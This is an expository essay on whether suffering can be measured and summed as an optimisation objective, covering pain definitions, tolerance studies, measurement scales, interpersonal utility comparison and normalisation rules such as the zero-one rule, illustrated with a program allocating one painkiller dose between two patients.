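# Aggregate suffering as a numerical objective: comparing pain between people, health measures and reward design

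## What a numerical measure of total suffering has to specify

A measure of total suffering is a single number for how much suffering a group of people undergoes over some period. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) held that the best test of a law or policy is the net sum of the pains and pleasures that follow from it. Duncan, in *What Is Pain?*, points out that Bentham had many kinds of pain in mind, from pains of the senses to pains of awkwardness, of memory and of an ill name. Health services calculate a narrower version of this sum when they decide which treatments to pay for. Software meant to reduce suffering also needs such a number, because a program that chooses between actions has to compare them on some quantity.

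The objective is the quantity that engineers build a system to make as large or as small as possible. An optimiser is any procedure, however simple, that searches the available actions for the one that does best on the objective. In systems that learn by trial and error, the reward is the numerical signal from which the system learns what to pursue. None of these terms implies that the system understands what the number represents. An optimiser built to minimise a suffering score will lower the score if it can, but whether suffering also falls depends on how people constructed the score.

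Suppose a hospital ward has one dose of a painkiller left and two patients, Ana and Ben. The dose would lower Ana's pain rating from 8 out of 10 to 5, or Ben's from 5 to 3. A program that minimizes the sum of the two ratings would give the dose to Ana, because the total would then be 10 (5 + 5) instead of 11 (8 + 3). That may well be the right choice, but adding the ratings assumes that they track pain and that a point is worth the same in both patients, and neither assumption is obviously true.

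### Stimulus, pain, suffering and report

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definition of pain the World Health Organization and others adopted, revised its wording in 2020. The revised definition describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. The important word is "experience". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system activity that a harmful stimulus triggers. People can be injured without feeling pain, and they can be in pain when doctors can find no damage. The stimulus itself, such as heat, pressure or a cut, is even further removed from the experience, and according to IASP's earlier glossary, *Pain Terms* (2011), it "cannot be a measure of pain".

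Suffering is experience that is bad for the one who has it, including grief, dread and humiliation as well as bodily pain. Pain and suffering usually occur together, but not always. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* links suffering to wishing, during an experience, that it were not happening, and cites a finding by Body and colleagues that nearly one in five emergency patients with a high level of pain said they were not suffering. Clinics may also often record suffering as pain. *Psychological, cognitive factors and contextual influences in pain and pain-related suffering* measures intensity, unpleasantness and suffering separately, partly on the suspicion that some extremely high pain ratings include suffering that nobody asked about.

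Of these, the program on the ward receives only the report, such as Ana's 8. Her rating might be high because her injury is severe, because her nervous system turns an ordinary injury into a great deal of pain, because she is frightened, or because she tends to give high ratings.

### Enduring more and feeling less

People also differ in their pain threshold, the stimulus intensity at which they first report pain, and their pain tolerance, the greatest intensity or longest duration they are willing to bear. IASP would prefer to reserve both terms for the experience of pain, but laboratories can only measure the stimulus. A common test of tolerance is the cold pressor test, in which people hold a hand in very cold water for as long as they can stand it. Their times vary widely. In *Validity of the cold pressor test and pain sensitivity questionnaire*, the median was 54 seconds for women and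 83 seconds for men, and the middle half of the women lasted between about 30 seconds and nearly two minutes.

How long people can keep a hand in painfully cold water may depend partly on temperament, though those who last longer sometimes also seem to feel less pain. Pettersen, Aslaksen and Pettersen (2020), in *Pain Processing in Elite and High-Level Athletes Compared to Non-athletes*, tested 15 skiers and long-distance runners against 39 people who were not athletes. Nearly all the endurance athletes kept a hand in water at 2°C for the full three minutes allowed, while the non-athletes averaged just under two. Judging by their ratings, the athletes also seemed to feel less pain from heat. When a plate at the same temperature was held against everyone's forearm, the athletes rated the pain at about 46 out of 100 in the first round and 38 in the second, against 59 and 54 for the non-athletes.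 The sample is small and the difference in ratings modest, but *Neural mechanisms of pain processing differ between endurance athletes and nonathletes* describes the same pattern with heat. Once Pettersen and colleagues adjusted for fear of pain, training hours and two personality measures, however, the difference in cold-water tolerance between the endurance athletes and the non-athletes was no longer significant.

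Other people seem to feel the same pain but bear it for longer. In *Diminished responses to bodily threat and blunted interoception in suicide attempters*, people who had attempted suicide kept a hand in the water about 18 seconds longer than the comparison group. They stayed longer after the pain had peaked, but the time they took to reach mild, moderate or peak pain was not detectably different. Schneider and Fritz (2026), in *Increased pain resilience among heavy metal music festival attendees*, found that people tested during a German festival tolerated cold for longer than people tested the day before, with no significant difference in how soon pain began or how unpleasant it was. This result is much weaker because it appeared only when heavy drinkers were excluded, and not in the main analysis. In both studies, finding no significant difference in pain does not show that the pain was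 equal.

People with the same pain tolerance can also feel different amounts of pain. In *Pain Sensitivity, Psychological Factors, and Muscle Function in Male Athletes*, athletes with long-standing groin pain and healthy athletes gave up at the same average pressure, 89 kilopascals, but those with groin pain rated the pain at that point 9.7 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for the healthy athletes. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. So if Ben lasts twice as long as Ana in cold water, we can't tell from that alone which of them is in more pain now. A score based on tolerance would risk overlooking people who are in pain but endure it.

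### Whether a person's report can be wrong

If the stimulus cannot measure pain and tolerance is unreliable, we can ask people about their pain. How much their answers settle depends on what suffering is, and *Objective Suffering*, by Tate, describes a long-running dispute about this in medical ethics. On a subjective account, suffering is only a first-person experience, so nobody can tell a person that they are suffering, and it makes no sense to contradict someone who says they are. On an objective account, suffering is a condition that others can examine, like a broken bone, and people can be mistaken about whether they are suffering.

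The physician Eric Cassell gave the best-known subjective account of suffering, defining it as severe distress at losing one's wholeness as a person, or at a threat to it. Tate objects that this excludes many children, people with dementia and most animals, who may lack the durable sense of self that the definition requires, and that it does not allow for self-deception. Tate tentatively proposes instead that suffering is the experience of a gap between how things are and how they ought to be, which the person and the world produce together. This description is appealing, but it leaves open the hard question of how things ought to be, which someone must answer before the gap can be measured.

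Duncan goes further than Cassell in one respect. He argues that a patient who rates her pain at seven is expressing a feeling, not estimating a quantity that others could inspect, so it makes no sense to ask how precise her rating is. If ratings do nothing more than express feelings, it is strange to add them up. But Duncan also says that people disguise, minimise and sometimes exaggerate their pain, and it is hard to see how they could do that unless there were something for their reports to misstate.

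The dispute tends to merge two questions, what it is to be in pain and how to tell that someone is. The philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, whom the IASP task force consulted, complained that the old definition did the same. Even if suffering exists only as somebody's experience, a report of it can be false, because the person lied, misunderstood the scale or misremembered last night. The objective account also lets others overrule a sincere and clear-headed report of what someone feels now, which the subjective account rules out. IASP changed its wording slightly on this point. The draft note said that a person's report of pain should be "accepted as such and respected", while the final version, as Raja and colleagues record, says only that it should be "respected". The notes add that someone who cannot communicate may still be in pain, so a measure that relies on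 reports alone will miss infants, among others.

Under the subjective account, a nurse could check that Ben understood the scale and, if he did, would accept his rating of 5. Under the objective account, a doctor or a program could decide that Ben's 5 is really a 7, treating his protest as one piece of evidence among several. That decision may sometimes be correct, but the objective account gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the criteria.

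### The simplest formula and the choices inside it

Suppose that some number for the intensity of suffering is available for each person at each moment. The simplest objective then adds intensity over time and over people:

S = Σᵢ ∫ sᵢ(t) dt

Here sᵢ(t) is the intensity of person i's suffering at time t. The integral is the area under that person's curve, so three hours at a steady 8 come to 24 point-hours. The Σ adds these areas for everyone, and the system's task is to minimize the total, S. Computing S requires first deciding who counts, what s measures, how large its unit is, what level is zero, how duration affects the total and how to combine different people's suffering.

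Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides such decisions into three: standing (whom to include), measurement (how to get a value from each of them), and aggregation (how to combine the values). Baum is writing about AI systems that follow society's ethical views, but the division applies easily to suffering, and Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, already extends it to "morally relevant interests". Baum mainly argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the machine, because any procedure for making them has to start with some answer already in place. Baum compares this to voting, since women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

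Standing determines whose curves go into the sum. Children, future generations and animals are the contested cases. Moret argues that a system guided only by what humans want will protect animals only to the extent that humans care about them. The measure must also specify whether the list of people stays fixed. If S covers whoever is alive at the time, it falls when someone who is suffering dies.

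Measurement requires choosing between pain and suffering, and between reports and other evidence. The method can affect the results more than one might expect. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, in which annual rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. Much of that variation apparently came from differences in procedure. Aggregation combines intensity with duration and the number of people. The formula treats one hour at 8 as equal to eight hours at 1, and one person at 8 as equal to eight people at 1 for the same time, though many people would reject at least one of these equivalences.

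A measure of total suffering also has to specify its zero point, the level at which experience starts to be bad, which is easy to overlook. If a quick procedure hurts at level 6 for one hour and a slow one hurts at level 3 for three hours, the totals over the time each procedure lasts are 6 and 9, so the quick one has the lower total. But if experience only becomes bad at level 2, subtracting 2 from each level changes the totals to 4 and 3, and the slow one has the lower total. Moving the zero point makes no difference to the choice when both options cover the same people for the same time, but otherwise it can reverse it.

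### What arithmetic a pain score permits

In 1932, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science began debating whether sensations can be measured at all, and its 19 members still disagreed when it issued its final report in 1940. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until somebody explains what it means to add sensations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied that there are several kinds of measurement, each of which supports different arithmetic. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he distinguished them by how far one can change the numbers without losing information. Three of these kinds matter for measuring suffering.

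| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that lose nothing | Example | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which is greater | Any that keep the order | Hardness of minerals | Medians, percentiles |
| Interval | Also which differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Centigrade temperature | Means, comparing differences |
| Ratio | Also which ratios are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, periods of time | "Twice as much", percentages |

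If pain ratings are only ordinal, the ward program's choice of patient can depend on arbitrary numbers. Relabeling 3, 5 and 8 as 1, 5 and 7 preserves their order, which is all the information an ordinal scale carries. But Ana's relief falls from 3 points to 2 while Ben's rises from 2 to 4, so the dose goes to Ben. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal. He did not want to ban averaging on them, since it often leads to useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

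If the ratings form an interval scale, Ana's drop of 3 points is larger than a drop of 2 points would be for her. Comparing percentages is meaningful only if 0 on the scale is also a true zero, as it is for length but not for temperature in Centigrade. Without a true zero, the fact that Ben's rating would fall by 40 per cent and Ana's by 37.5 per cent is no reason to favour Ben.

Even if each patient had a perfect interval or ratio scale, the program still couldn't add Ana's points to Ben's, because their units could differ. It needs an exchange rate. Let one of Ben's points equal k of Ana's. In Ana's units, the dose relieves 3 points if she gets it and 2k if Ben does, so Ana should have it if k is below 1.5 and Ben should if k is above 1.5. Their zero points don't matter, because the comparison is between changes. This assumes that the relief lasts equally long in both patients. If it lasted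 four hours in Ana and six in Ben, the totals would be 12 and 12k, and the threshold would be k = 1.

A program that adds raw ratings sets k to 1, even though philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone could ever discover its value. The accuracy of the ratings is a separate problem.

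## Whether suffering can be compared between people

The ward program's choice depends on k, the number of Ana's points that equal one of Ben's. If nothing about the two patients determines k, then whoever sets k decides who gets the dose. Most of the literature on this problem is about utility, a number that represents how well off someone is or, in much of modern economics, only which outcomes that person prefers. The same arguments apply to suffering with the sign reversed.

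### Being worse off and gaining more

Comparing levels means judging which patient is in more pain now, while comparing differences means judging which of them the dose would help more. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people can make both kinds of comparison. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he points out that ethical theories differ in which kind they need. Maximizing a sum requires comparing differences, because the sum depends on how much each person gains or loses. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, which requires comparing levels if "worst off" means lowest in utility. Everyday comparisons are mostly about differences, as in Harsanyi's example of deciding which of his friends would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert.

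On the ward, the two approaches can favour different patients. Suppose a rating of b from Ben corresponds to kb + c on Ana's scale, where c allows for a different zero point, and let k be 1 and c be 4. Ben's 5 is then as bad as a 9 from Ana, so he is worse off. The dose still relieves 3 points in Ana and only 2 in Ben, so minimizing the sum means giving it to Ana. That leaves Ben at 9, whereas giving it to Ben leaves him at 7 and Ana at 8. Minimizing the worst remaining pain therefore means giving the dose to Ben. If c is 0 instead, both rules favour Ana.

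Comparing levels can also settle how differences compare, as long as each patient has an interval scale, which economists call a cardinal utility function. Suppose we knew that Ana's 8 is as bad as Ben's 5, and that her 5 is as bad as his 3. The 3 points between her ratings would then represent the same difference in suffering as the 2 points between his, so k would be 1.5. Harsanyi uses this reasoning to show that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of differences. The reverse does not follow, because knowing k does not tell us c.

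With ordinal scales, someone can consistently accept comparisons of levels and reject comparisons of differences, but not the reverse. If we could measure every possible reduction in Ana's pain against reductions in Ben's, we could also measure the reductions in Ana's pain against one another, and her scale would no longer be merely ordinal.

### What the exchange rate would measure

People invented pain scales, but k could still be a matter of fact. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, argues that how good something is for a person is not itself a number, just as a person's height is not. If both were numbers, it would make sense to ask whether something's goodness for you is greater than your height. People assign numbers to welfare as they assign kilograms or grams to a mass.

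In Nebel's framework, each person has a set of values, which are the degrees to which things can be good or bad for that person. If welfare is comparable between people, they all share one set. If Ana and Ben share a set, k is like the number of grams in a pound. The units are arbitrary, but once we choose them, the conversion is fixed. If they don't share a set, looking for k is like looking for the number of grams in a degree of temperature. Nebel leaves open whether people share a set. Even a shared set would not be enough for adding welfare across people, because the values might have an order without there being any fact about the sizes of the gaps between them.

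### Robbins's argument

In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins persuaded much of his profession that economists, as scientists, had no business comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. He was objecting to a use of the law of diminishing marginal utility, which he discusses in the last chapter of his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). According to this law, an extra pound is worth less to someone the more pounds that person already has. Some economists had inferred that moving money from the rich to the poor raises total welfare, but the law only concerns what a pound is worth to the same person at different times. Set out in steps, the sceptical argument is roughly this:

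1. Nobody can observe another person's mind.
2. People can observe one another's behaviour, but someone's choices show only the order in which that person ranks the options.
3. A comparison is factual only if observation could settle it.
4. So no comparison of one person's satisfaction with another's is factual.

Robbins's position was milder than its reputation. An article on the free-market site Mises Wire points out that he did not dismiss such comparisons as meaningless in his 1938 reply to a critic, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. There he called the practical implications of their disagreement "very slender". He thought of the comparisons as value judgements, which people may have good reason to make but should not present as science. On this view, the designers of the ward's program chose k and should have to defend it as a value judgement.

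**Other people's minds.** Minds are unobservable in the sense that only Ana feels Ana's pain, but scientists infer many things they cannot observe from their causes and effects. If being unobservable were enough to make a judgement unscientific, nobody could know that Ana is in pain at all, or that the dose helped her, and few economists would accept that.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng compares the turn economics took in the 1930s to behaviourism, which barred thoughts and feelings from psychology until psychologists abandoned it. He asks the reader to imagine being bitten by a harmless ant and being thrown into boiling water. Most people would agree that the difference between the two for the reader is at least a hundred times the difference for Ng between being bitten and not being bitten. Ng grants that closer comparisons may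 be difficult, but says that difficult is very different from impossible in principle. A sceptic could reply that the agreement shows only a shared attitude, which is hard to believe about boiling water. But the example gives little help in deciding whether k is above or below 1.5.

Choices that involve risk can show more than the order in which a person ranks outcomes. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a cardinal utility function from a person's preferences between gambles. Suppose Ana would rather have pain at level 5 for certain than toss a coin between level 3 and level 8. If we derive her utilities this way, going from 8 to 5 is a bigger improvement for her than going from 5 to 3. Harsanyi notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow and Rawls objected that such utilities merely express attitudes to gambling. Ana's choice, for example,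 may show only that she dislikes taking risks with her pain.

Even if we set this objection aside, the sceptic can make nearly the same argument. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten would not change any of her choices, including those between gambles. We may be able to infer from her choices how her own reliefs compare, but not how large her unit of utility is next to Ben's.

The most vulnerable step in the sceptic's argument is the claim that only what observation can settle is factual. Harsanyi traces this claim to logical positivism, a movement that tied meaning to verification, and thinks the movement led economists to exaggerate how hard it is to compare ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, agrees with the sceptic that people's welfare cannot be compared if information about it can come only from preferences. But he thinks welfare can be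 compared, so he concludes that information about it must also come from elsewhere.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, take a similar view of the evidence. If Donald gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, he loses far less than the child can expect to gain, and they find any theory that denies all such facts implausible. The claim that the child can expect to gain more than Donald loses does seem more certain than the claim that every fact must be observable. But this reply works best for extreme cases, and many decisions where people would want a measure of total suffering are not extreme.

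### Harsanyi's common psychological laws

Harsanyi offers an account of what a comparison is about. If everyone had the same utility function, he says, there would be no problem, because Ana could find out how bad Ben's situation is for him by considering how bad it would be for her. People actually differ in how much they get out of the same circumstances. Harsanyi assumes that these differences have causes, and writes:

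Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is person i's position, meaning i's economic and non-economic resources. Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that make i's utility function different from other people's, and it reflects i's genes, education and life experience. V represents the psychological laws that determine how much utility someone with those characteristics gets from that position. Because R contains everything that makes people differ, V is the same for everyone. Harsanyi calls V an extended utility function.

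For Ana and Ben, A would include the injury and whether the patient has had the dose, and R would include how easily pain frightens them and how earlier pain has affected them. Anyone who knew V could calculate how much the dose would reduce each patient's suffering, in the same units, and could work out k from the results. But nobody knows V. Harsanyi accepts that we know very little about these laws, that we each rely on a personal and imperfect estimate of them, and that we should expect significant errors, especially about people whose culture and background are very different from ours. He argues, however, that a judgement can easily be mistaken without being meaningless. If Ben's nurse underestimates his pain, she is wrong about a fact, namely how much pain he is in.

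The equation alone does not refute the sceptic. If someone multiplies V by ten for everybody with Ben's characteristics and leaves it unchanged for everybody else, the result is still a single function of positions and characteristics, and it fits everyone's choices equally well. To rule it out, Harsanyi needs to assume that people react in much the same way once we allow for the known differences between them. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, reports that Harsanyi called this the similarity postulate and defended it as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. That is a good reason to reject an unexplained tenfold jump for people like Ben, but a weaker reason to reject a version of V whose unit grows gradually with, say, age or anxiety, since that may be no more arbitrary than a constant unit.

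Harsanyi also concedes that we may be unable to make some comparisons. He imagines people who claim to greatly enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, however hard he tries to understand it. He may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few personal or political decisions depend on cases like this. He counts pain among the ordinary misfortunes that can be compared, but a doctor who cannot see why a patient is in so much distress faces a somewhat similar problem.

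### Understanding people as a way of comparing them

Some philosophers argue that we can understand other people only by comparing them with ourselves. Gandjour traces this idea to Donald Davidson, who held that understanding what someone does involves attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that in doing so we project some of our own states of mind onto them. On this view, if I take Ben's wincing and his request for the dose as signs that he badly wants relief, I am relying on what it is like for me to want something badly.

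According to Gandjour, Ruth Weintraub objected that even if interpreting people forces us to assign everyone a utility scale with the same limits, it does not follow that we can compare how intense their preferences are. Mauro Rossi tried to justify such comparisons with a principle of similarity, according to which interpreting others requires us to believe that they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. If that belief is justified, we can work out how strongly Ben wants relief by considering how strongly we would want it in his place.

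Gandjour replies that the principle covers only people in the same circumstances, and that comparing people in different circumstances requires something more. This seriously limits its use on the ward, because Ana and Ben have different injuries. Even if we must assume that people are like us in order to understand them, the assumption could be false of a particular patient. Understanding also requires only a rough similarity. A nurse could understand Ben whether k was 1 or 2, but the right patient to treat would depend on which it was.

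### People with different tastes

Harsanyi's reply leaves open what makes one life better than another on the scale that V provides. Many economists would say that only preferences can, and Harsanyi also tried to build comparisons from preferences. Greaves and Lederman explain the idea with two diners. Makena prefers meat, and Laurence prefers fish. Each may also have an extended preference, such as a preference for being Makena, with Makena's tastes, eating meat, over being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, eating fish. Such a preference compares two people's lives, so it has the form an interpersonal comparison needs. If everyone had the same extended preferences, their shared ranking could serve as the ranking of who is better off.

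Harsanyi argued that everyone has the same preferences between lives, when each life is described together with the tastes of the person living it. Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, and another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi thought that they disagree only because the descriptions are incomplete, and that they would agree if each description also included what caused the tastes. According to Broome, this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is for.

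Greaves and Lederman adapt an example from Broome to show the mistake. Olga values intellectual achievement above high earnings, and Neil does the reverse. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking. Learning how bankers come to love banking does not change her mind, because her upbringing still shapes what she thinks of both lives.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, finds a deeper problem with Harsanyi's instruction to imagine standing in someone else's shoes. If a woman born in 1980 could not possibly have been born in the first century BC or the sixteenth century AD, she cannot compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's by imagining herself living each. People may also prefer a life for reasons that have nothing to do with how good it is for the person living it. Someone who believes wrongdoers should suffer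 might prefer being a wrongdoer in prison to being one who got away, although prison is worse for the wrongdoer.

Adler therefore replaces empathy (taking on another person's point of view) with sympathy (caring about that person). To compare two outcomes for Cleopatra, Sue considers which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. This does not work for comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because nobody can care only about one person and only about another at the same time. For comparisons between people, Adler asks for a judgement about who is better off.

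This avoids both problems, but Greaves and Lederman object that it abandons the aim of basing comparisons on preferences, since a judgement about who is better off is a belief. They also think Sue's difficulty is less serious than it looks, because people can have preferences about being someone else while knowing who they are, just as a sick person can prefer to be cured while knowing that no cure will come. Gandjour complains that Adler's account can only rank people, although Adler intends it to cover differences as well.

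What defeats the approach, in Greaves and Lederman's view, is disagreement. Suppose that Ana and Ben would each rather be treated at the east hospital than at the west. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ana in the west than Ben in the east, and would rather be Ben in the west than Ana in the east. If we write > for "is better off than" and respect all of these preferences, we get:

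Ana (east) > Ana (west) > Ben (east) > Ben (west) > Ana (east)

This is a circle, and no ranking of welfare can be circular. It arises because Ana thinks Ben's life would go better in the west, although he prefers the east, and Ben thinks Ana's life would go better in the east, although she prefers the west. Harsanyi excluded such cases by assuming that everybody accepts each person's preferences about their own life. But Olga might think so little of a banker's preferences that she would want them to go unsatisfied if she had to have them herself.

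Greaves and Lederman see three ways for the approach to continue, none of them attractive. It can let people's extended preferences conflict like this, but then its ranking will not always match what people prefer for themselves. It can count one life as at least as good as another only if all rational, well-informed people agree, but then lives they disagree about are not comparable. In a country of any size, at least one person will probably disagree about almost any pair of lives. Or it can require complete agreement among rational people, but then the account is circular, because it ranks lives by what rational people prefer and counts people as rational only if they prefer the better life.

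In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman examine Adler's rule that one life is at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as highly. They show that this rule leaves most lives incomparable, since a single person with unusual preferences can block a comparison. That makes the rule of little use, though a few gaps might be tolerable. Pivato's *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010), for example, models comparisons with an explicitly incomplete ranking. Greaves and Lederman favour letting the comparison of two lives depend partly on how people rank other lives, which breaks one of Arrow's conditions for combining preferences fairly.

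Welfare could still depend on preferences. Greaves and Lederman suggest that supporters of the preference view could compare people by the structure of their rankings, which leads to the rescaling rules that economists use, or could treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that is comparable between people. The second option fits the way parents talk when they say that one child wants the last scoop of ice cream more than another does, but the sceptic denies that such comparisons are possible, and this option assumes that they are.

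### Whether pain is an easier case

Comparing pain avoids much of this trouble. Olga and Neil disagree about whose life is better because they value different things, but how much a burn hurts Neil does not depend on what Olga values. Greaves and Lederman note that hedonists, who hold that welfare consists of pleasurable experience, could base comparisons on the similarity of people's brain states. Human nervous systems are very similar. If a certain pattern of brain activity accompanies severe pain in Ana, it would be surprising if the same pattern accompanied mild pain in Ben. This argument also uses Harsanyi's similarity postulate, but with better support, because some of the relevant characteristics are parts of the body that doctors can examine.

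Shared physiology gives the clearest answer when two people's bodies respond alike. When they respond differently, we still need to know how much a difference in brain activity changes how the pain feels. Asking people to rate their pain doesn't settle this, because each person uses their own units and we don't know how those units compare. Physiology therefore makes some values of k much more plausible than others but doesn't determine the exact value.

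Defining suffering may also bring desire back into the comparison. If a pain is bad for Ana because she wants it to stop, comparing her suffering with Ben's involves comparing how strongly each of them wants their pain to stop, and the sceptic's argument applies again. Alternatively, pain may be bad at least partly because of how it feels. The economist A. C. Pigou, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, made a similar distinction between satisfaction and desire. People sometimes want things that disappoint them, and Pigou cites the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's remark that he did not judge pleasures to be greater exactly in proportion to their influence on his will. The people who kept a hand in cold water for longer without reporting less pain may be a similar case, in which the urge to escape did not match the intensity of the pain.

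Experience may not be all that matters to welfare. Adler describes a "Fakespeare" who has all of Shakespeare's experiences, including the belief that he is writing masterpieces, but whose plays are junk. Adler judges Fakespeare's life to be much worse than Shakespeare's. The example is an objection to treating the person who suffers least as the best off, but not to comparing suffering, which is a kind of experience.

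Suppose, then, that the sceptic is right about preferences but wrong about experience. The total amount of pain on the ward would be a real quantity, even if nobody could measure it exactly, but the total satisfaction of preferences would not. Evidence about k would have to come from indications of how pain feels, such as reports and physiology. What Ana would pay or risk to get the dose would show how she ranks her own options, but not how her relief compares with Ben's.

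The program would also have no factual way to weigh pain against things that matter only because people want them. If the hospital had to choose between buying another dose for Ana and extending visiting hours so that Ben could see his daughter, the program could compare Ana's pain with any distress Ben would feel at not seeing his daughter. But weighing the rest of his wish to see her against Ana's relief would be a value judgement, as Robbins thought all comparisons between people were.

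## Rules for putting people on a common scale

Even if the exchange rate k has a true value, the program on the ward needs some number to work with before anyone finds out what it is. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for getting one. Most of them divide each person's points by some quantity w that serves as that person's own unit. One of Ben's points is then worth

k = w(Ana) / w(Ben)

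of Ana's. As before, Ana gets the dose if k is below 1.5, and Ben gets it if k is above 1.5. The rules below take w from the range of a person's scores, from their spread, from the smallest change the person can notice, or from how much the person gets out of something that everybody values.

### The zero-one rule

The zero-one rule sets everyone's worst state to 0 and best state to 1:

uᵢ*(x) = (uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ)

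Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in state x, and w is the gap between the person's best and worst. Suppose that in the ward's records, Ana's past ratings run from 2 to 9 and Ben's from 1 to 5. Higher ratings are worse, so Ana's 9 and Ben's 5 become 0, and Ana's 2 and Ben's 1 become 1. The dose would move Ana from 0.14 to 0.57, a gain of 3/7 or 0.43. It would move Ben from 0 to 0.50, a gain of 2/4. The implied k is 7/4, or 1.75, so Ben gets the dose, which went to Ana under the raw ratings.

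Under the zero-one rule, nobody can gain influence just by using bigger numbers. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) lists this among the reasons for normalising, since otherwise a person who reported enormous utilities would outweigh everyone else. Multiplying all of Ben's ratings by ten changes nothing, though he could still get the dose by claiming that tonight's pain is the worst he has ever had. Many people also find the rule fair because it gives each person the same distance between best and worst, a little like giving each person one vote.

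### Hausman's argument

In a 1995 article, the philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the rule without appealing to fairness. He considered the theory that people's welfare depends only on how well the world matches their preferences, regardless of what they feel. On this theory, a utility is only a position in a person's ranking of possible states, so comparing Ana with Ben means comparing how high each stands in their own ranking.

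Hausman thinks it is nearly hopeless to match people by their positions in ordinal rankings. We could count the options above and below each patient's position, but the count would depend on how finely we divided the options and how many states each patient had imagined. If gambles count as options, there are infinitely many on both sides of any middle position, so we can match people only at the top and the bottom. An unbounded cardinal scale is no better, because the distance to either end is infinite for everyone.

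If each person has a cardinal scale with a top and a bottom, though, someone at the bottom has no preference satisfaction, so nobody can have less. Hausman supports this by imagining that Ben is at the bottom of his ranking and that his preferences then turn into Ana's, leaving him at the bottom of the new ranking too. His preference satisfaction hasn't changed, because he had none before and has none now. He is now level with Ana at her bottom, so he must have been level with her at her bottom before the change. The same argument applies to the top. Once both ends match, each person's cardinal scale fixes everything in between, and the result is the zero-one rule. Anyone who says that Ana's worst is lower than Ben's must be comparing something other than preference satisfaction, such as how it feels.

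The scale in this argument covers everything a person has ever conceived of, which is far more than a few weeks of pain ratings. If two patients are in the same condition, the one who is better at imagining bliss therefore counts as worse off, because the top of that patient's scale is further away. Similarly, a patient who is better at imagining horrors counts as better off. Hausman agrees that these results are implausible as claims about welfare. He still thinks the rule is the right way to compare preference satisfaction, so he concludes that welfare is not preference satisfaction.

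Weintraub's reply to Hausman, also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, breaks Hausman's argument into three premises: only the zero-one rule can compare preferences, that rule is unfair, and a conception of welfare is untenable if it allows no ethically acceptable comparisons between people. Weintraub thinks that Hausman's arguments for the first premise fail, and that the third, if true, would also count against other plausible conceptions of the good. The view that suffering is a kind of experience still seems better placed than the preference view, even though nobody has an agreed way of comparing experiences either. Hausman's complaint is that preferences yield the wrong comparison, which seems worse than not yet knowing the right one.

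Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, gives a simpler example of the wrong comparison. John and Sevilla each have their best option, so the zero-one rule counts them as equally well off, even though John is depressed and Sevilla is happy. Defending the rule by denying that John's best option could leave him depressed requires a claim about how choices relate to feelings, and the rule relies on choices in order to avoid needing any knowledge of feelings. For a measure of suffering, this objection seems to me decisive against reading the rule as a statement of fact, because the measure is supposed to detect John's depression.

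### Risk attitude and intensity

The ward's calculation used pain ratings to set the numbers between 0 and 1, but economists more often use gambles. To find Ana's utility for moderate pain, they look for the probability p at which she has no preference between moderate pain for certain and a gamble that puts her in her best state with probability p and in her worst state otherwise. Her utility for moderate pain is then p.

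Reading p as a measure of welfare requires the further assumption that people maximise their expected welfare when they choose between gambles. Sevilla, following Broome, calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis. The axioms of expected utility do not include it. They require only that choices be consistent in certain ways, so a person can satisfy them by being consistently cautious or consistently bold.

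Suppose two patients feel the same in every state, and moderate pain feels halfway between their worst and best states. The bold patient will trade moderate pain for a gamble between the best and worst states if the chance of the best is at least 50 per cent, while the cautious patient requires at least 80 per cent. Their utilities for moderate pain are therefore 0.5 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. If one dose would take either patient from the worst state to moderate pain, the program gives it to the cautious patient, whose utility would rise by 0.8 rather than 0.5. If the dose would take either patient from moderate pain to the best state, the program gives it to the bold patient, whose utility would rise by 0.5 rather than 0.2. In each case the relief would feel the same to both patients, so the program's choice depends only on their attitudes to risk.

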